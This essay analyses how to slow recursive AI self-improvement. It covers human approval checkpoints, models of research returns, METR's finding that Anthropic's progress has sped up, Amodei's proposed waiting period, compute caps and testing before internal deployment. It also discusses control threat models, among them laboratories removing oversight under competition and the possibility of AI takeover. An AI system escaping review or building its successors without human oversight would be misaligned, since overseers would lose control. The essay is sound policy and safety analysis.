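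Another objection is that human checkpoints slow work down. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check ship about 25% more pull requests. Some of the difference may come from who those users are, since they chose the feature, but manual approval clearly takes time. A related argument is that poor oversight is acceptable once AI makes fewer mistakes than people. *Flow-by-Flow* responds that if the volume of work triples while the error rate halves, the number of errors still rises by half.

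Review is harder when reviewers understand less than the system they review. They can sometimes judge results without following the reasoning, for example by running a proposed change on tasks with known answers. They can also refuse changes that nobody can explain. But no quick test shows what a new reward will do to a model over many rounds, and a reviewer who cannot predict this can only guess whether to approve it. Requiring approval then slows the rate of change, which gives monitors more time but does not make the approved changes any more likely to be right.

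Competition may lead companies to remove even useful checkpoints. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice, and argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for the likely outcomes. In a simple version, two laboratories would each rather both keep their checkpoints than both drop them, but each gains an advantage by dropping its own whatever the other does, so both drop them. A promise to keep "a human in the loop" would not solve this, because a rival cannot tell whether the human reviews changes carefully or just signs off on them. Laboratories could make the promise easier to check by letting an outside auditor see how long changes wait for review, how often reviewers reject them and how many planted errors reviewers catch.

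## Would a waiting period steady the loop in which AI helps build the next AI?

A rival can check a laboratory's promise to wait more easily than its promise to review changes carefully, because checking a wait requires only two dates, the day the laboratory finished training a model and the day it first used that model for research. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of this kind for the slowest loop, in which each AI model helps build its successor. How much a wait could achieve depends partly on whether that loop can keep accelerating on its own.

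### When does AI research speed itself up?

Economists often assume that ideas get harder to find because researchers pick the easy ones first. For AI, this assumption leads to a threshold. *Software efficiency* is how much a model can do with a given amount of computing power. Suppose each doubling of the total research done so far produces r doublings of software efficiency. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling software efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many of them on the same chips.

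Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers do the work:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) / 2

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Five doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 15.5 years |
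| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.25 | 1.7 times | 0.87 times | 1.9 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | 1.4 years |

If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even without new chips or staff, while if r is below 1, progress continues but slows. Burtsev's R marks the same kind of threshold. With r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within the first 20.5 months, so some limit it leaves out would have to take hold before then.

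Research also needs experiments, which use computing power. A simple version of the model gives labour and experiments equal weight, so research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, twice as many AI researchers then produce only 1.4 times as much research, and the threshold rises from r = 1 to r = 2. With r = 1.25, each doubling would take 23% longer than the last instead of 13% less. Buying chips would speed up research, but that speedup would be part of the loop only if better AI models earned the money to pay for the chips.

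The true threshold could be lower or higher than 2. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, which eases the shortage of chips. But if extra thinking can't replace experiments at all, adding more AI researchers wouldn't help beyond some point.

### How fast the loop is running

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has made the most detailed outside measurement. Its team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

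The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

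Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both software and computing power. If each used to contribute one unit a year and computing power still does, software must contribute three units to double the total from two to four. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold rise in software progress. If labour and experiments have equal weight, labour must then have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve.

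A fixed tenfold uplift would raise the pace only temporarily, because each new idea takes more work than the last. The uplift has to keep growing for the doubled pace to continue without faster growth in computing power. The loop sustains itself only if the models' own improvement keeps increasing the uplift, and one year at a higher speed doesn't show that it will.

### Friction or runaway

Nathan Lambert, who writes about how laboratories train language models, expects losses in this loop to keep growth closer to linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) says a runaway requires a closed loop in which each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last and the process loses no efficiency. He thinks friction will undermine all of these assumptions, even as AI models become central to building their successors.

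Lambert argues, in part, that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the model elsewhere. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who held that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. In Burtsev's formula, both effects would lower R, because the friction would lower χ, the share of a gain that survives into later research, and the brake would raise σ, the rate at which progress gets harder.

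Lambert wrote in March 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. That finding is evidence against linear progress, but only on the well-specified tasks where he expects AI to do best. METR's evaluators also looked for signs of the losses he describes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The redactions make it hard to judge how visible such bottlenecks would have been.

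Cotra calculates that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows the work down.

One assumption, about how fast AI's research judgement improves, can account for much of the disagreement. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models research as a chain in which a system runs small experiments and tries the best result at full scale, and the improved score then has to reflect something useful. That last step takes a kind of judgement that is hard to train because nobody can score it quickly. If AI gets better at this judgement as fast as at the rest of research, the model predicts that AI will begin to outperform top experts at nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If the judgement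 improves at a sixth of that speed, the date moves to February 2029. Lambert's argument gives some reason to prefer the slower version, but it doesn't measure how fast this judgement improves.

### The wait that Amodei proposes

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risks, if researchers used the time to improve alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

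Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned this into a proposed law. It treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from the routine use of models to filter data or speed up chips to "full RSI", in which models would build their successors, generation after generation, without human intervention or understanding. To keep companies away from full RSI, he suggests that they wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

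Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use its earlier models.

Anthropic separately delayed the start of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no security or safety incident prompted the delay, and reports that Anthropic will extend it if its safeguards are not ready by January. The delay happens once, whereas the 14-day wait would apply to every new frontier model.

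### How much time the waits would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effects of a waiting period using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. The project's Eli Lifland also used its modelling in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), but he reported different milestones and included an estimate of the effect of the pretraining delay.

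| Measure | Milestone it postpones | Postponement | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
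| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

A 60-day wait can postpone superintelligence by more than 60 days because the loop repeats. Slower research delays the next model, which then starts helping with its successor later. In the amplifying toy model with g = 0.5, a delay of one round moves a hundredfold gain from the 12th round to the 15th. The postponement is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

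The pretraining delay has an even smaller effect. Researchers can keep improving their methods until January, and the postponed training run can then use the better methods, which recovers most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but a single delay of this kind does not change the rest of the loop.

The estimates are generous to the waits because Lifland assumes that the 60–90 day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that released many small upgrades might seldom have to wait. A regulator would also have to decide how many of the frequent updates to a model like Cursor's add up to a new model.

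All the figures in the table also rest on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. When ronbodkin changed one assumption, the date moved by 20 months, about five times the effect of a 60-day wait. The models are therefore more useful for explaining why a wait delays the date by only a few months than for predicting how many.

### A control rod or a delayed neutron?

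Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" and says it would keep the loop from accelerating out of control. In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits an atom, which releases two or three more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The loop gain, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reactor's power grows if k is above 1, holds steady if k is exactly 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in lowers k and can bring it below 1.

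A waiting period slows an amplifying loop but does not make it settle, because each improvement still feeds into research in full, only later. If the loop would have accelerated without the wait, it can still accelerate with it.

Reactors do, however, depend on a natural delay for control. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, more than 99% of the neutrons appear almost at once. The other 0.65% or so, called *delayed neutrons*, come from the decay of the fragments about 13 seconds later on average. If all the neutrons appeared at once, a typical reactor with k at 1.001 would double its power in less than a tenth of a second. Because k exceeds 1 only when the delayed neutrons are counted, doubling takes about 40 seconds, which leaves time to move a control rod.

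Amodei's proposal is more like delayed neutrons than a control rod. Delayed neutrons slow the growth in power only while k is below about 1.0065, and even then the control rods have to stop it. Above that, the immediate neutrons can sustain the growth by themselves, and the power may surge before an operator can react.

A waiting period has a similar weakness, since some of the loop continues during it. In the 60 days, a laboratory can improve the tools and prompts around its older model, find cheaper ways to run it, and run more copies of it. If these improvements could sustain accelerating progress on their own, the wait would do little to slow it. They probably can't do so forever, because frozen weights limit what scaffolding can achieve. But nobody knows how far today's models are from that limit, and each time a wait ends, the laboratory gets a slightly better model to use during the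 next one.

A wait resembles a control rod in one respect, because it limits how far the loop can get ahead of its overseers. With r = 2 and no wait, the formula for research returns gave infinitely many doublings within 20.5 months. A fixed wait rules that out, because the models that can do research over the next 60 days already exist. Progress could still accelerate from one 60-day period to the next, but people would have had at least 60 days to study every model doing the research.

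### What would lower the gain

A rule would work like a control rod only if it reduced how much each improvement in AI adds to later research. A *freeze* would do this by keeping every model above a set level of capability out of AI research. Gains above that level would then no longer speed up the research by supplying better AI researchers, although people and older models could still make progress.

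A cap on computing power is harder to classify. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while customers and safety research get more. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That is longer than any delay in the table, although the milestones differ.

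In the returns model, a constant cap lengthens every doubling time by the same factor but leaves r unchanged. If research ran at a third of its former speed, a six-month doubling would take 18 months. With r = 1.25 and no shortage of experiments, the next would take about 16 months and the one after that about 14. The loop would still accelerate, but from a slower start. To lower the gain, the cap would have to tighten as models improved. For example, if a new model made each hour of computing twice as productive in research, halving the permitted hours would keep total research effort constant.

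The cap is also harder to verify than a wait. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen describe how a company would log each job its chips run, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the "everything else" category, and an outside auditor would check the disclosure. Much research improves both safety and capability, so companies would have an incentive to put it in the unrestricted category. Dean and Larsen think the basic method is too weak to counter that incentive, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

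elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waits and freezes, or slightly better. If politics allowed it, they would combine them, because a cap slows research at once while a wait or freeze has more lasting effects. In control terms, that combination makes sense. Each round gets slower, and overseers get longer to respond before its results reach the next.

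### Time to test before use

The best case for a waiting period is that it puts testing before use, which matters more than the months it adds. Laboratories often use a new model internally long before they release it, so it could affect its successors before anyone has finished testing it. A waiting period adds a checkpoint on the model that does the research, which is one of the places where human approval matters most, and sets a minimum length for it that nobody can shorten to meet a deadline.

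annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how such a rule could operate. The developer would file a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days after that, it could use those weights only for safety testing. The period might start at ten days and rise to 90, since some faults of more capable models take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or in large groups of agents.

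The developer could keep training the model during the wait. If the rule blocked training too, companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and they would save better methods for later, as with the pretraining delay. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to respond to a model that was already causing harm. This exception resembles the fast return to a safe version that other checkpoints need.

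A 14-day wait leaves time only for tests that take less than 14 days, and METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July but came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later, by which time even a 90-day wait would have ended. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. However, METR's evaluators were not working to such a deadline, and embedded evaluators could probably do some of the work while a model is still in training.

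A failed test also has to be able to keep the model from starting research. If a model fails on day 50 and may start on day 60 anyway, the wait has only postponed the harm. Either the government needs the power to block the model, or the company has to commit to stopping. Amodei's legislative proposals would let the government block the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

The value of the extra time depends on how much safety work gets done in it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. At the budget used for these figures,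 the best rule that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

This suggests that a laboratory could get much of the benefit without slowing down. But Gan chose the starting probabilities for illustration, and the result assumes that more computing power reliably produces useful safety knowledge. A waiting period would help more with safety work that takes time regardless of computing power, such as watching how a model behaves over months of use.

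### Longer waits, or a stop

Critics mostly object that the plan is too weak. Gould and Bostock doubt that waits of this length would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland welcomes a wait of 60 to 90 days as a first step and calls the 14-day version "non-negligible", partly as practice, but wants longer waits. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which Lifland wrote with other forecasters, raised the idea of letting only AIs trained at least nine months earlier assist with AI research.

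In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wants Anthropic to stop. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where nobody can control the result, 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if all progress ceased during each wait. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

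Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks very low risk requires many years of slower progress, far more than the United States could take alone given its lead over China. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

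Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Much of his dispute with Lifland is about how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year or two of careful work is enough, a wait combined with a cap on computing power might provide much of that time. If it takes many years, a fixed wait of 60 or even 90 days is far too short, and only a rule that lowers the loop's gain and keeps it low could provide enough time.
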